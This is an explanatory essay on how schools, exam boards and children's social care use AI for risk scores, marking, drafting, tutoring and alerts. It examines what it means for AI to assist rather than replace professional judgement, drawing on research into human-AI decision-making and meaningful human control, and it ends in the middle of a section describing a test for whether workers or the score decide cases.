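# Human Judgement and AI in Schools and Children's Services: What It Means to Keep a Person in Charge

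## What the rule says and where it applies

Child-facing services, such as schools, nurseries, child protection agencies and school counselling services, have staff who work directly with children or make decisions about them. In recent years, many of these services have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) to score risk, mark work, write records, tutor pupils and raise alarms. Governments, regulators and professional bodies have mostly responded with the same rule, that AI may assist professional judgement but must never replace it. Professional judgement means a reasoned decision that a trained and accountable person makes about a particular child when rules do not settle the matter.

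Ordinary marking shows why the rule is harder to apply than to state. A history teacher has thirty essays to mark, and her school's software has already produced a proposed mark and a paragraph of feedback for each. The proposed mark for the first essay is 14 out of 20. She skims the essay, sees nothing wrong with 14, and clicks to approve. If she had marked it from scratch, she might have given it 14 as well, or 12, or 17. The school will record the mark as hers either way. Whether the software assisted her judgement or replaced it depends on what "replace" means, and the bodies that issue the rule seldom define it.

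### Five uses of AI

A risk score is a number used to rank cases by the predicted chance of a stated outcome, such as a child entering care within two years. The inputs are records that public agencies already hold on the family, such as earlier referrals. The score goes to the worker who makes the screening decision, which is whether to investigate a report about a child. The *AI Glossary for Children's Social Care*, from CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care and protection, lists helping to prioritise referrals and flagging patterns as typical uses of such an algorithm.

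Marking software takes in a pupil's answer and a mark scheme, and returns a mark, often with feedback. Teachers act on the mark in class, and exam boards act on it in public examinations. *Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026), a working paper for England's exam regulator Ofqual, distinguishes older engines, whose workings an expert can trace in full, from large language models, the text-predicting systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Even experts struggle to explain why a language model produced a particular mark, and the same answer may get a different mark on a second run. The paper also describes several ways to involve people in marking. The software can mark first, with an examiner second-marking every script or only a sample. Examiners can monitor only the statistics, or people can mark first and use the software to check their work.

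Drafting and transcription tools turn a recording of a home visit or a teacher's rough notes into a transcript, a summary, a draft assessment or a letter to parents. The social worker or teacher edits the text and signs it. The Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) lists other such uses in England, including translation, searches through complex case histories and "identifying gaps in support". The last of these goes beyond paperwork, because working out what support a family lacks is a good part of what a social work assessment is for.

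An AI tutor responds to a pupil's question or attempted answer with a hint, an explanation or another exercise. The pupil usually acts on this output without an adult checking it first, and teachers get involved afterwards, if at all. In its product safety standards for England, *Generative AI* (2026), the Department for Education expects suppliers to build tutors that start with hints and show a full solution only after the pupil has made a genuine attempt. It also wants teachers to receive regular data on how often each pupil asks the software to do the pupil's work.

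Alert systems monitor what pupils type. Under the same standards, they should warn staff when a pupil searches for or accesses harmful content, or makes a disclosure that points to a possible safeguarding problem. Before the product goes live, a school must enter the contact details of its designated safeguarding lead, the member of staff responsible for child protection. High-risk alerts must reach that person within an agreed time. The lead then decides whether to speak to the pupil, ring the parents, call the council or do nothing.

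### How the outputs go wrong

Risk scores and alerts direct attention to some children and away from others, and they can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is an alarm about a child who is not at risk, and a false negative is the absence of an alarm about a child who is. The proportion of alarms that are false depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all the children who are at risk.

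In an imaginary school of 1,000 pupils, 20 are at serious risk in a given term. The alert software catches 90% of the pupils at risk and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It therefore raises 18 correct alerts, misses 2 pupils at risk, and raises 49 false alerts about the other 980. The safeguarding lead receives 67 alerts, and nearly three in four are false. In a setting where 100 pupils in 1,000 are at risk, the same software produces 90 correct alerts and 45 false ones, so two in three are correct. A school therefore learns little about how likely an alert is to be correct from a supplier's claim that a product "catches 90% of pupils at risk".

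The example also shows a limit of review. The lead can weed out the 49 false alarms by looking into each alert, but nothing on her screen points her to the 2 pupils the software missed, so somebody has to notice them without an alert.

Generated text can contain different kinds of errors. A language model can produce fluent statements with no basis in the material it received, an error known as hallucination. A summary of a home visit might include a remark the mother never made, written in the same style as her real remarks. The reader cannot tell them apart from the summary alone and has to check the recording or their own memory of the visit. Omissions are at least as difficult, since there is no odd sentence to notice. In marking, the error is usually a score that is too high or too low, such as a 14 that should have been a 17, and Williamson warns that a system's stated confidence in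 its output does not necessarily match its accuracy.

### How many services use it

Teachers' use of AI has grown quickly. *How can we empower teachers to use AI without undermining their professionalism* (Education Policy Institute, 2026) reports that two fifths of teachers used it in the government's Technology in Schools Survey for 2024 to 2025. Their main purposes included lesson planning, administration, written feedback and marking. *The Hour AI Gave Back, and Who Took It* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the figure was about 80% in a YouGov poll of 1,033 UK teachers, double that of a year earlier. BETT, an educational technology trade show, paid for the poll and has an interest in a high number. Regular use can also be fairly light. *Safe and effective use of generative AI in education*, a blog post from Third Space Learning, a company that sells to schools, cites an April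 2026 Teacher Tapp poll in which one teacher in five had planned their most recent lesson with AI.

The usual argument for these tools is that they free staff to spend more time with children. The YouGov results on this are mixed. Of the teachers who used AI, 51% said it had reduced their workload, but only 35% worked fewer hours and 55% worked the same hours. One in ten said AI had increased their workload (Kenney, 2026, *AI use 'cuts teacher workload but not hours worked'*). School policy lags behind use. In a February 2026 National Education Union survey cited by the Education Policy Institute, only half of teachers said their school had a policy on AI for staff and students.

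Much less is known about the use of AI by councils, which run children's social care in England. When the government opened its call for evidence, *AI and other digital technology in children's social care* (2026), in March, it said it had "limited information" on how practitioners use the technology. The Local Government Association has since surveyed councils nationally for *Data and digital maturity in children's social care* (2026), which covers whether children's services teams use AI, which tools they have and what guidance staff receive. Eichler (2026) reports an Ada Lovelace Institute study based on interviews with 39 social workers in 17 councils. Many said the tools saved time. The social workers differed widely on how accurate the tools were and who was responsible for checking them, and they had no settled view of which uses were appropriate in statutory work. The interviews show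 that the tools are in use and that practice is uneven, but the sample is too small to estimate a national rate of use.

Ministers are pushing for more use of AI. The press release for the November 2026 social care guidance leads with a pilot in Swindon in which an AI tool cut social workers' administrative time by 63% and the time to write up an assessment from 4 hours to 1.5. The pilot was in adult social care, and the release gives no figures on the accuracy of the assessments.

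### The rule in official words

England's Department for Education has held roughly the same position since 2023. The October 2023 version of its *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in education* says that AI tools "cannot replace the judgement and deep subject knowledge of a human expert". *AI in schools and colleges* (2025), on the department's Education Hub blog, says that AI "could never be a substitute for teachers' professional judgement" or for their personal relationships with students. The department still allows teachers to mark with AI if they check the output, and it leaves final responsibility with them and their school. The BBC's *Teachers can use AI to save time on marking, new guidance says* reports that, according to the department's training materials, such marking should be "low-stakes".

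The OECD, the intergovernmental body that runs the PISA tests of 15-year-olds, states the rule most concisely. In a January 2026 blog post, it said that generative AI should "assist professional judgment, not replace it", and it objected to letting machines make high-stakes educational decisions "on their own". The American Association of Colleges for Teacher Education (AACTE) published its *AI Framework for Educator Preparation* in August 2026, which says AI should "augment, not replace" a teacher's expertise, relationships and judgement. AACTE asks for meaningful human oversight of all high-stakes educational decisions. It goes further than the others by proposing that teacher-training programmes, where feasible, let staff, trainees and pupils decline particular AI tools on ethical, pedagogical or privacy grounds.

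The strictest reading of the rule comes from social work. Social Work England's *Exploring AI in social work practice* (2026) summarises a roundtable that the regulator held in Birmingham in May. Participants agreed that AI must not replace the human element of social work, "nor should it play any role in making decisions about someone's care", and they wanted regulation to make this explicit. These are the participants' views as the regulator summarised them, and they are not binding.

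Taken literally, the roundtable's position is hard to reconcile with what the government now encourages. If a social worker reads an AI summary of a case history before deciding whether a child needs a protection plan, AI has played a role in the decision because the summary determined which facts she saw. Yet ministers promoted both summaries and searches of case histories in November. The Chief Social Worker for Adults took part in the roundtable and also welcomed the November guidance. Perhaps participants meant only tools that recommend an outcome. If so, their position depends heavily on the distinction between a recommendation and a record, and the example of "gaps in support" suggests that the two cannot always be separated.

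The statements also differ in legal force. The November guidance, the Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), is non-statutory. Ofqual's regulations are binding, and Ofqual confirms in *Using AI in marking* (2026) that an exam board that used AI as the sole means of awarding marks would break them, because they require human judgement in marking decisions. Data protection law also imposes binding duties.

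### Four meanings of "replace"

Software most plainly replaces a professional when it makes the decision itself, such as awarding a mark or closing a referral without any person acting. Ofqual's ban and the OECD's phrase "on their own" both address this case. A service can easily avoid this kind of replacement by having somebody approve every output.

Software can also settle a decision that a person formally makes. If the history teacher approves thirty marks in ten minutes, all as the software proposed, that is delegation, in which the AI output decides the matter in practice, whoever signs it off. In decision support, the output is one input to a decision that still depends on the professional's own assessment of the case. Demands for "meaningful" oversight, from AACTE and from the Birmingham roundtable, seem to be aimed at delegation, though neither body spells out what would count as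 meaningful. Williamson treats the type and degree of human involvement that would suffice as an open regulatory question, and points out that human review can cancel the savings that made the software attractive.

Some work also builds the judgement that people need for later decisions. By reading thirty essays, a teacher can discover that half the class has confused an alliance with an empire. CELCIS slides on AI note-taking make a similar case for social work, where writing up notes prompts the reflection that practitioners need for their decisions. Williamson lists a loss of assessment expertise among the risks of having people mark less, and the roundtable participants worried about "skills depletion". Nobody has handed over a decision in these cases, but the same people may later be less able to recognise a bad output.

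Finally, software can replace a professional's relationship with a child. A pupil who takes a worry to a chatbot may never take it to a teacher, and this can happen without any professional making a decision. The OECD post rules out AI that poses as a young child's friend or confidant, and England's product standards include provisions against emotional dependence.

A service can obey the rule in one of these senses and break it in another. A social worker who checks every line of an AI-written visit note against her own memory still makes the decision, but she hasn't done the thinking that writing the note would have required. An outright ban on AI in decisions about care would not solve that problem if officials still classed the note as paperwork.

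## Professional judgement and the case for protecting it

A primary school reports that a seven-year-old boy has come in hungry and unwashed every day for three weeks. The social worker who takes the case has to work out why. His parents may be neglecting him, his mother may be ill, or the family's benefits may have stopped. She then has to decide what to do, which could be anything from arranging a food parcel to applying to the courts. Official guidance narrows her options, but she still has to choose between them.

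### What professional judgement consists of

The sociologist Andrew Abbott described professional work as applying abstract knowledge to individual cases. *Does bibliometric research confer legitimacy to research assessment practice?* summarises his theory, in which that work consists of diagnosis, inference and treatment. Diagnosis identifies the problem in terms the profession recognises, treatment is the response, and inference is the reasoning that connects the two when the connection is not obvious. *Integrating care for neurodevelopmental disorders by unpacking control* gives the example of an engineer repairing a bridge, who cannot just reuse the blueprint from her last repair and has to calculate what this bridge needs. Similarly, a social worker may conclude fairly quickly that a child is being neglected and still face a hard inference about how to respond, because parenting classes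 help some families and do nothing for others.

Sometimes a professional does not yet know which problem she is solving. In *From Technical Rationality to Reflection-in-Action*, Schön (1983) criticised Technical Rationality, his name for the view that professionals apply scientific theory and technique to reach agreed ends, such as health in medicine. Nathan Glazer, whose work Schön discusses, classed education and social work as "minor" professions partly because their ends are shifting and ambiguous. In *The Reflective Practitioner*, Schön argued that when a client's situation is uncertain, unique or unstable, the professional needs reflection-in-action, which means rethinking the problem while working on it. For example, a social worker who arrives to assess neglect may realise halfway through the visit that the mother cannot read the letters about her benefits.

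Both accounts describe judgement at its best. In *Street-level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky looked at the conditions in which teachers, police officers and welfare workers exercise judgement in practice, and found that their jobs are inherently contradictory. Their employers expect them to respond to individuals, but they have too many cases to do so and must process people in bulk. At best they find routines that treat the public fairly, but at worst they fall back on favouritism and stereotypes, and may say they are drawing on experience.

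Professional judgement overlaps with prediction, rule-following and personal opinion, but it differs from each of them. A prediction states how likely an outcome is, and a decision also needs a view of how much each possible mistake matters. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, give the standard formula in their study of radiologists. If p is the probability that a problem is present, the decision-maker should act when

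p / (1 − p) > cost of a false positive / cost of a false negative.

Suppose a child protection agency thinks that missing a child in danger is nine times as bad as investigating a safe family. It should then investigate whenever the risk is above 10%. If it thinks missing the child is only four times as bad, the threshold rises to 20%. The agency cannot determine from data on past cases whether nine or four is right. This calculation also leaves out what an investigation would achieve. Two children with the same risk may need different responses because one mother has asked for help and the other has stopped answering the door.

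Rules settle some matters before anyone has to use judgement. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes a county in the western United States where a report becomes eligible for a screening team if, for example, a child under six lives in the home or agencies have closed two earlier reports within a year without investigating. A clerk or a simple program could apply that test, but it does not determine whether to investigate, so the team has to decide. Staff can also follow rules where they should use judgement. ANZSOG, a school of government for Australia and New Zealand, warns that accountability systems can produce "checklist behaviour", in which staff attend to whatever managers measure.

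Professional judgement differs from personal opinion in the reasons given for it. A social worker who says "I had a bad feeling about the father" has given an opinion. If she says that the father answered every question she put to the boy, and that the boy watched him before speaking, a colleague can examine her reasons and disagree with them.

None of this shows that professionals judge well, and they have an interest in saying they do. Carrigan (2023), in *Generative AI, the threat of automation and the treatment/diagnosis link*, draws on Abbott's warning that a profession whose diagnoses lead too automatically to set treatments invites others to take over its work. A profession therefore benefits from keeping some inference to itself. Carrigan adds that professions sometimes defend an intervention because only they can perform it, even when they lack evidence that it works. The rule that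 AI must not replace professional judgement needs arguments that would persuade someone outside the profession.

### What the professional knows

A system works only from the data it receives. The most familiar argument for protecting professional judgement is that the professional on the case knows relevant things those data leave out, and can use them to make a better decision than the system would make without her. If so, a service that removes her from the decision loses useful information.

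Good evidence supports the claim that professionals have information that AI tools don't use. The risk score that Haim and Vaithianathan study draws on the agency's existing records and ignores the details of the new allegation. A report that a girl has a fresh burn could therefore produce the same score as a report that she missed a dental appointment. In Agarwal and colleagues' radiology experiment, doctors' assessments of chest X-rays were 4% closer to an expert panel's when the doctors could also see the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not use.

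The weaker step is the claim that professionals use their extra information well. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas, on questions such as how psychiatric patients would respond to treatment. The formulas mostly did as well or better. By 1996 there were 136 such studies, and Meehl wrote in a new preface that "not more than 5 percent" favoured the clinician (transcribed in Pollock, *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*). The full meta-analysis of those studies, published by William Grove and colleagues in 2000, found that the formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, although in many studies the two were roughly level. Clinicians did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person, which counts against the idea that a face-to-face meeting gives the professional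 an edge. A later review, *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), concluded that Meehl's early findings had held up well.

One large advantage of a formula is that it gives each fact the same weight every time. A social worker who dealt with a child's death last month may weigh a bruise differently this month.

Meehl accepted that a person may know something a formula doesn't, and gave a famous example. A formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight because he goes nearly every week. A human observer knows that he broke his leg this morning and correctly predicts that he will stay at home. But people who are allowed to overrule a formula tend to make too many exceptions, many of which turn out to be ordinary cases. The philosophers Bishop and Trout conclude that experts making high-stakes judgements would often do better to ignore most of the evidence and use a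 formula that "a smart 8-year-old could solve".

That conclusion goes too far for the boy who comes to school hungry. The studies compared ways of combining information to predict an outcome that researchers could later check, but much of a social worker's job is finding that information. In an early comparison on shock therapy, the formula clearly did better, yet some of the facts it used were impressions of the kind that psychiatric staff habitually form. The evidence therefore gives a council good reason to send someone to the house, but much less reason to let that person's overall impression override a well-tested prediction.

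### What each child is owed

Another argument, from fairness, comes from the Oxford computer scientist Reuben Binns. In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022), he defends human discretion as a way to secure individual justice, by which he means assessing each case on its own merits, without generalising from earlier ones. A statistical model scores the boy according to what happened to other children with similar records. More data would make the comparison group smaller and more like him, but his score would still depend on a group. If justice entitles him to have his case assessed on its own merits, and only a person can do that, then a person has to decide.

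But people generalise too. An experienced social worker recognises neglect because she has seen it before, and a teacher recognises an essay worth a 14 from others she has marked. The sociologist Wilbert Moore, whom Schön quotes, pointed out that if professional problems were unique in all respects, solutions would be "at best accidental". A more defensible version of the argument is that the decision needs someone who starts from general knowledge and stays alert to facts that make this child an exception. A professional can fulfil that duty to look at the child properly and still get the decision wrong.

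A harder objection to answer is the evidence that children in similar circumstances get different decisions from different professionals. Haim and Vaithianathan accept that discretion lets staff tailor decisions to unforeseen circumstances, but they also report unjustified variation between officials, and even in the same official's decisions over time. They describe inconsistency among child protection workers as a lingering problem. They cite a study by Rami Benbenishty and colleagues (2015), which gave 828 practitioners in Israel, the Netherlands, Northern Ireland and Spain a written account of the same suspected maltreatment case. Risk assessments and recommended interventions differed between countries and with the practitioners' own attitudes to child welfare, such as how favourably they viewed taking children into care. The researchers also varied whether the mother agreed to her child's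 removal, but this made no difference.

Marking shows a similar pattern. In 1912 the American researchers Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott sent copies of the same pupil's English paper to well over a hundred teachers, and the marks ranged from about 50 to the high 90s out of 100. Modern exam boards train and monitor their examiners, and agreement is much better. Even so, in its 2018 research on marking consistency, Ofqual estimated that the chance of a candidate receiving the "definitive" grade, the one that senior examiners' marks would produce, ranged from 96% in mathematics to 52% in combined English language and literature. Some of the disagreement in English is reasonable, since two good examiners can value different things in an essay, but a candidate may still miss a university place because of it.

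Software can reduce this kind of variation. A conventional risk model gives the same score to the same record every time, although a language model may not, as Williamson noted about marking. But if a model underrates the danger to children whose families have recently moved and have few local records, it will do so for every such child in the area. Human errors are more scattered, so another worker has some chance of noticing what the first one missed. A service that cares about individual justice has to compare the two patterns of error, which requires measuring how far its own staff disagree.

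### Someone to answer and someone to listen

A court can remove a child from his parents, and a grade can deprive a pupil of a university place. People affected by such decisions can reasonably demand reasons and expect somebody to face consequences if the reasons were bad. Software can generate an explanation, but nobody can strike it off a professional register. Defenders of the rule infer from this that a person must make the decision.

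The premises don't quite support that conclusion, because people already answer for decisions they did not make. A head teacher answers for her staff's marking, and a director of children's services answers for thousands of decisions about families she has never met. A director could also answer for a scoring system that she had chosen and tested and could still withdraw. Requiring a social worker to sign off each case may make matters worse if she cannot tell whether the score is right. The family would then have someone to complain about but no better explanation of the decision, and theories of blame differ on whether it would be fair to hold the social worker responsible.

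A director can explain why the council uses the score and how often it is correct, but that doesn't answer the boy's mother, who wants to know why social workers are asking questions about her son. Someone has to be able to give reasons that refer to her family, and to withdraw the decision if those reasons prove false. This supports having a person who knows the case, but it doesn't show that the person must have made the original assessment unaided.

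Article 12 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children who can form views the right to express them "in all matters affecting the child", and to have them given due weight according to the child's age and maturity. The article specifically includes judicial and administrative proceedings, where a representative may speak for the child. In 2009 the UN committee that monitors the convention added that the decision-maker should tell the child the outcome and explain how the child's views were considered. The United States has signed the convention but never ratified it, so the article does not bind American agencies, which include many of those that pioneered risk scores.

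The argument from Article 12 is that giving due weight to a child's views requires a decision that can change because of what the child says. A score calculated from old records cannot change in that way, so someone who can listen to the child and alter the outcome must take part. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, observes that research on human oversight usually centres on the professional who operates the system and neglects the person affected. Ji asks whether that person keeps room to "understand, question, and reshape" the decision. The paper is not about children, but the question applies well to them because they can rarely appeal or take their case elsewhere.

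Having a professional in charge does not guarantee that a child is heard or that the child's view is given weight. A social worker can write an assessment without ever speaking to the child alone, and some teenagers might tell a chatbot things they would not tell her. An AI system could collect a child's account and pass it on, perhaps more faithfully than a tired adult. Article 12 does not require the listener and the decision-maker to be the same person, or either to belong to a particular profession. But it does require that the child's view be given weight, which does not happen if a chatbot records that the boy is frightened of his uncle and the council bases its decision on a score that takes no account of fear.

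### Whether people and AI decide better together

Many supporters of the rule assume that a professional working with AI will outperform whichever of the two does better alone. Researchers call this demanding standard complementarity. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines it as a yes-or-no property of a particular way of working together, on a particular task and set of cases. Evidence that teachers and software complement each other in marking fractions would therefore be little evidence that they do so in marking history essays.

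Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, applied that test to 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured differences with Hedges' g, where 0.5 is a gap in average performance of about half a standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23). This loss was concentrated in tasks where participants chose between fixed options. In tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, the combination had a small advantage that could have been due to chance.

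The results depended largely on whether people or the AI did better alone. Where people did better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI did better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One set of experiments in the review used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. If that is correct, a reviewer adds most on tasks that people already do well, where the service has little need for the software.

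The radiology experiment helps to explain how a second source of information can fail to improve a decision. Agarwal and colleagues gave 227 professional radiologists chest X-rays with or without AI predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so a panel of five specialists set the standard for accuracy. The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and the best possible combination of its predictions and theirs would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, they moved their own assessments towards them but on average became no more accurate. Their accuracy improved when the AI's predictions were confident and fell when they were uncertain.

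To find out why, the researchers modelled how each radiologist combined the two sources:

log(final odds) = b × log(evidence from the AI) + d × log(odds from own reading).

For someone who combines the AI's evidence with their own correctly, b and d both equal 1, and "evidence from the AI" means only what it adds to the radiologist's own reading. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading (b was less than d). They also treated the two as independent although both came partly from the same X-ray, so they counted the shared evidence twice. According to the model, underweighting the AI would alone still have left them better off with it than without it, but the double-counting could make them worse off.

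The same mistake could happen in child protection. A social worker reads that a family has had four earlier referrals and puts the risk to a child at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Then she sees a high risk score. Suppose that such a score, taken by itself, multiplies the odds by 4. Applying that figure would bring her to even odds, or 50%, but it would count the referrals twice, because they are largely why the score is high. Since she has already read the file, the score should multiply her odds by only 1.5, which gives about 27%.

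Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists could learn to combine the information properly, a hospital would do best to send most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who had not seen its prediction, and few to a radiologist with AI assistance. This result weakens the case for a rule that makes assisted judgement the default. But the AI in the experiment dates from 2019, and its users had only a short introduction to it, so longer practice might reduce the errors.

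The same general pattern appears with newer AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse experiments on generative AI. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new since the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself. Results varied widely between experiments, and the team's own checks of what the agents extracted were small. Still, the two reviews found the same pattern in almost entirely different studies. In the newer review, combinations did better when people and AI handled separate parts of a task, although the researchers treat this as a lead for further experiments.

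For a school or council, the comparison with people alone may matter more. If the law or public opinion rules out fully automated decisions, a tool that helps staff do better than they did before is worth having. Haim and Vaithianathan cite a randomised trial in which hospitals reported fewer injuries to children after child protection workers gained access to a risk score. The meta-analyses undermine the separate claim that human review can be expected to make a good system's decisions more accurate.

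### If the software is more accurate

Suppose a council tests its screening process on 100 cases for which it later learns the right answer. Its workers alone get 80 right, the software alone gets 90, and the workers using the software get 86. These figures are invented, but the pattern is what we would expect from the meta-analyses when software outperforms people. Keeping a worker in the decision results in four more mistakes than using the software alone, and some of those mistakes concern children in danger.

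The argument from professional knowledge loses most of its force here, because it depends on workers' judgement improving decisions, and in the test it made them worse. A worker may still know something that the software doesn't, such as this morning's burn, and the council should make sure that the decision takes it into account. The council could add the fact to the software's inputs or let workers override the software for a short list of specified reasons, but it would have no grounds for giving them a general power to override on instinct.

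The figures only partly undermine the argument from individual justice. They count against the claim that individual attention leads to more accurate treatment. They don't bear on the claim that the boy is owed someone's attention regardless of the result, but defenders of that claim must then say how many mistakes about other children that attention is worth. They have a stronger reply where the test of accuracy is narrow. Software may predict very well whether a child will later enter care, which a council can check, but entering care is not the same as having needed to. A prediction, however accurate, also can't settle how the council should weigh a missed case against an unnecessary investigation. People still have to make these judgements, though managers and elected councillors may be better placed to do so than a social worker looking at one file.

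A council remains answerable for its decisions, and families keep their right to be heard, even when its software is more accurate than people. A mother can demand reasons from a council whose system is right 99 times in 100, and her son still has the right to express a view. Neither right requires a social worker to redo the software's prediction. The council could instead have the social worker meet the boy before it decides, record what he says where it can affect the outcome, explain the decision to the family, and reopen it if they show that a fact is wrong. All of this takes time, and the social worker will have less of it for the boy if the council has her check scores she cannot improve.

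## How to tell decision support from delegation

If a council involves a social worker in every screening decision, her name will be on every file, however the council uses its software. Her name shows who is accountable for the decision, but not how she reached it. The file can look the same whether she read the referral, rang the school and concluded that the family needed a visit, or saw a red score and clicked "investigate".

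How often she agrees with the software is not much more informative. A careful worker with a good tool will agree with it most of the time, and a worker who overrides it twice a month has not necessarily thought about her other cases. To find out whether the software settles the decision, a council has to ask what the worker would have decided if the facts of the case had been different and the score had stayed the same.

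Researchers on autonomous weapons faced this problem earlier, because armies also promise to keep a person in charge. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) argues that having a person "in the loop" is not enough. The person may lack the information or options to affect the outcome, as when the job is "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on", a phrase the paper takes from Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre. Even a person with a real choice may be unable to respond properly in the circumstances, or may not know what the system can and can't do.

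### Stages and levels of automation

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting on the choice. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, which the paper describes using a ten-point scale that Sheridan and William Verplank devised in the 1970s. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out that option if a person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a set time. At level 10 it acts without regard to anyone.

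Applied to child-facing services, the four stages look roughly like this.

| Use of AI | Gathering information | Analysing it | Choosing | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score for a screening decision | Software pulls old records; worker hears the caller | Software calculates the risk | Worker | Worker |
| Summary of a home visit | Software transcribes the recording | Software selects what to include | Social worker | Social worker |
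| Proposed essay mark | Software reads the essay; teacher may too | Software compares it with the mark scheme | Software proposes, teacher approves | Software records the mark |
| AI tutor | Software reads the pupil's answer | Software looks for the mistake | Software picks a hint | Software shows it |

Parasuraman and his colleagues thought that designers could often automate the first two stages heavily, but should be more cautious about automating choices where mistakes have serious consequences. Many official statements similarly support AI summaries but reject AI decisions. But a summary can settle the decision, because it determines which facts the social worker has in front of her when she chooses.

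The model also describes a system's design, and people use the same design differently. At level 5, one teacher may mark each essay herself before looking at the proposed 14, while a colleague approves the whole pile. The automation researchers Jamieson and Skraaning accept a similar criticism, that models of types and levels may fail to describe how operators behave in real complex systems. The stages help locate where software could take over a decision, but a service still has to look at what its staff do.

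### In, on and over the loop

The education researcher Inge Molenaar adapted levels of automation to classrooms in a chapter for the OECD's *Digital Education Outlook 2021*. Her scale runs from full control by the teacher to full automation, with four levels between them. In teacher assistance, the software supplies information, such as a dashboard of pupils who are stuck, and the teacher decides what to do. In partial automation, the software takes over one task, such as choosing each pupil's next exercise. In conditional automation, it handles more tasks and signals when the teacher should step in. In high automation, it runs most of the activity, and the teacher seldom has to step in.

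Molenaar's levels fit teaching better than simply requiring a teacher's approval. If thirty pupils each do twenty exercises in a lesson, the software makes 600 choices, and no teacher could check them all before they take effect. A teacher can still have some control over these choices, and the different kinds of control have common names.

A human in the loop must act before an AI output takes effect. A safeguarding lead is in the loop if nobody contacts a pupil's parents until she decides to. A human on the loop watches a system that acts by itself and can interrupt it, like a teacher who can step in when her dashboard shows that an AI tutor has given a boy the same kind of fraction nine times. A human over the loop decides whether to use the system at all, for what purpose and within what limits, and can withdraw it. In a school this is usually the head. Usage varies. Singapore's Model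 AI Governance Framework, for example, treats "over" and "on" as the same thing, so a supplier that promises a human "over the loop" should define the term.

The person who reviews a system's alerts may have less influence than the person who sets its threshold. Suppose the head finds that there are too many safeguarding alerts and halves their number by raising the threshold. She has decided, without reading them, that the safeguarding lead will never see dozens of pupils' messages.

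### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for meaningful human control, and neither requires a person to approve each output. A system meets the first, which they call tracking, if its behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons for acting and to the relevant facts. They build this condition from two older ideas in philosophy, both about how a person would have responded if things had been different. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza held that people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it would have responded to good reasons to do otherwise. Robert Nozick held that people know something only if they would not have believed it had it been false.

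A system can give good results and still fail this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. It appeared to work well, but most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the software was detecting the snow. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. A marking engine could make the same kind of mistake if the best essays in its training set happened to be the longest. Its marks would look accurate, but it would give a short, excellent essay too low a mark.

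The reasons that a system tracks can be those of its designers, policymakers or legislators rather than those of the person using it. A council might decide that every report of a burn on a child under two requires a visit, and have software apply the rule. The outcome then follows the councillors' reasons, so people remain in control even though no social worker exercises judgement. Delegation and loss of control are therefore separate problems. Control also does not guarantee a good outcome, because a system can correctly apply a bad policy.

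The other condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. In a military example from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, tracing fails because programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will make the moral decisions, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do.

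The same failure could happen in a council. A girl with a fresh burn might get a low risk score because the score ignores the new allegation. The supplier's data scientist knows the score has this limit, but assumes that social workers allow for it. The social worker knows that she answers for the decision, but she closes the case because she assumes the score has taken the allegation into account. Each has only half of the understanding that tracing requires, so neither can prevent the mistake.

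Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude from this that people who use a system should check that it lets them do what they ought to do, and that designers should make that check reasonably easy. A service can also limit where the system operates. They give the example of a self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists. Engineers can keep the car under control by giving it a separate lane. Similarly, a school could choose not to use marking software on poetry.

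### The same-score test

A council can test for tracking with its own files. It selects 100 reports that received the same high risk score. In 50 of them, the caller gave a serious account, such as a fresh burn and a frightened child. In the other 50, the account was benign, such as a missed dental appointment. The scores match because this kind of score uses only older records, not the caller's account. The council then counts how many reports in each group its workers chose to investigate.

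If they investigated 49 of the serious reports and 48 of the benign ones, the caller's account made almost no difference, and the score is deciding. If they investigated 45 and 15, the workers are deciding. The measure is the gap between two proportions:

gap = share of serious reports investigated − share of benign reports investigated.

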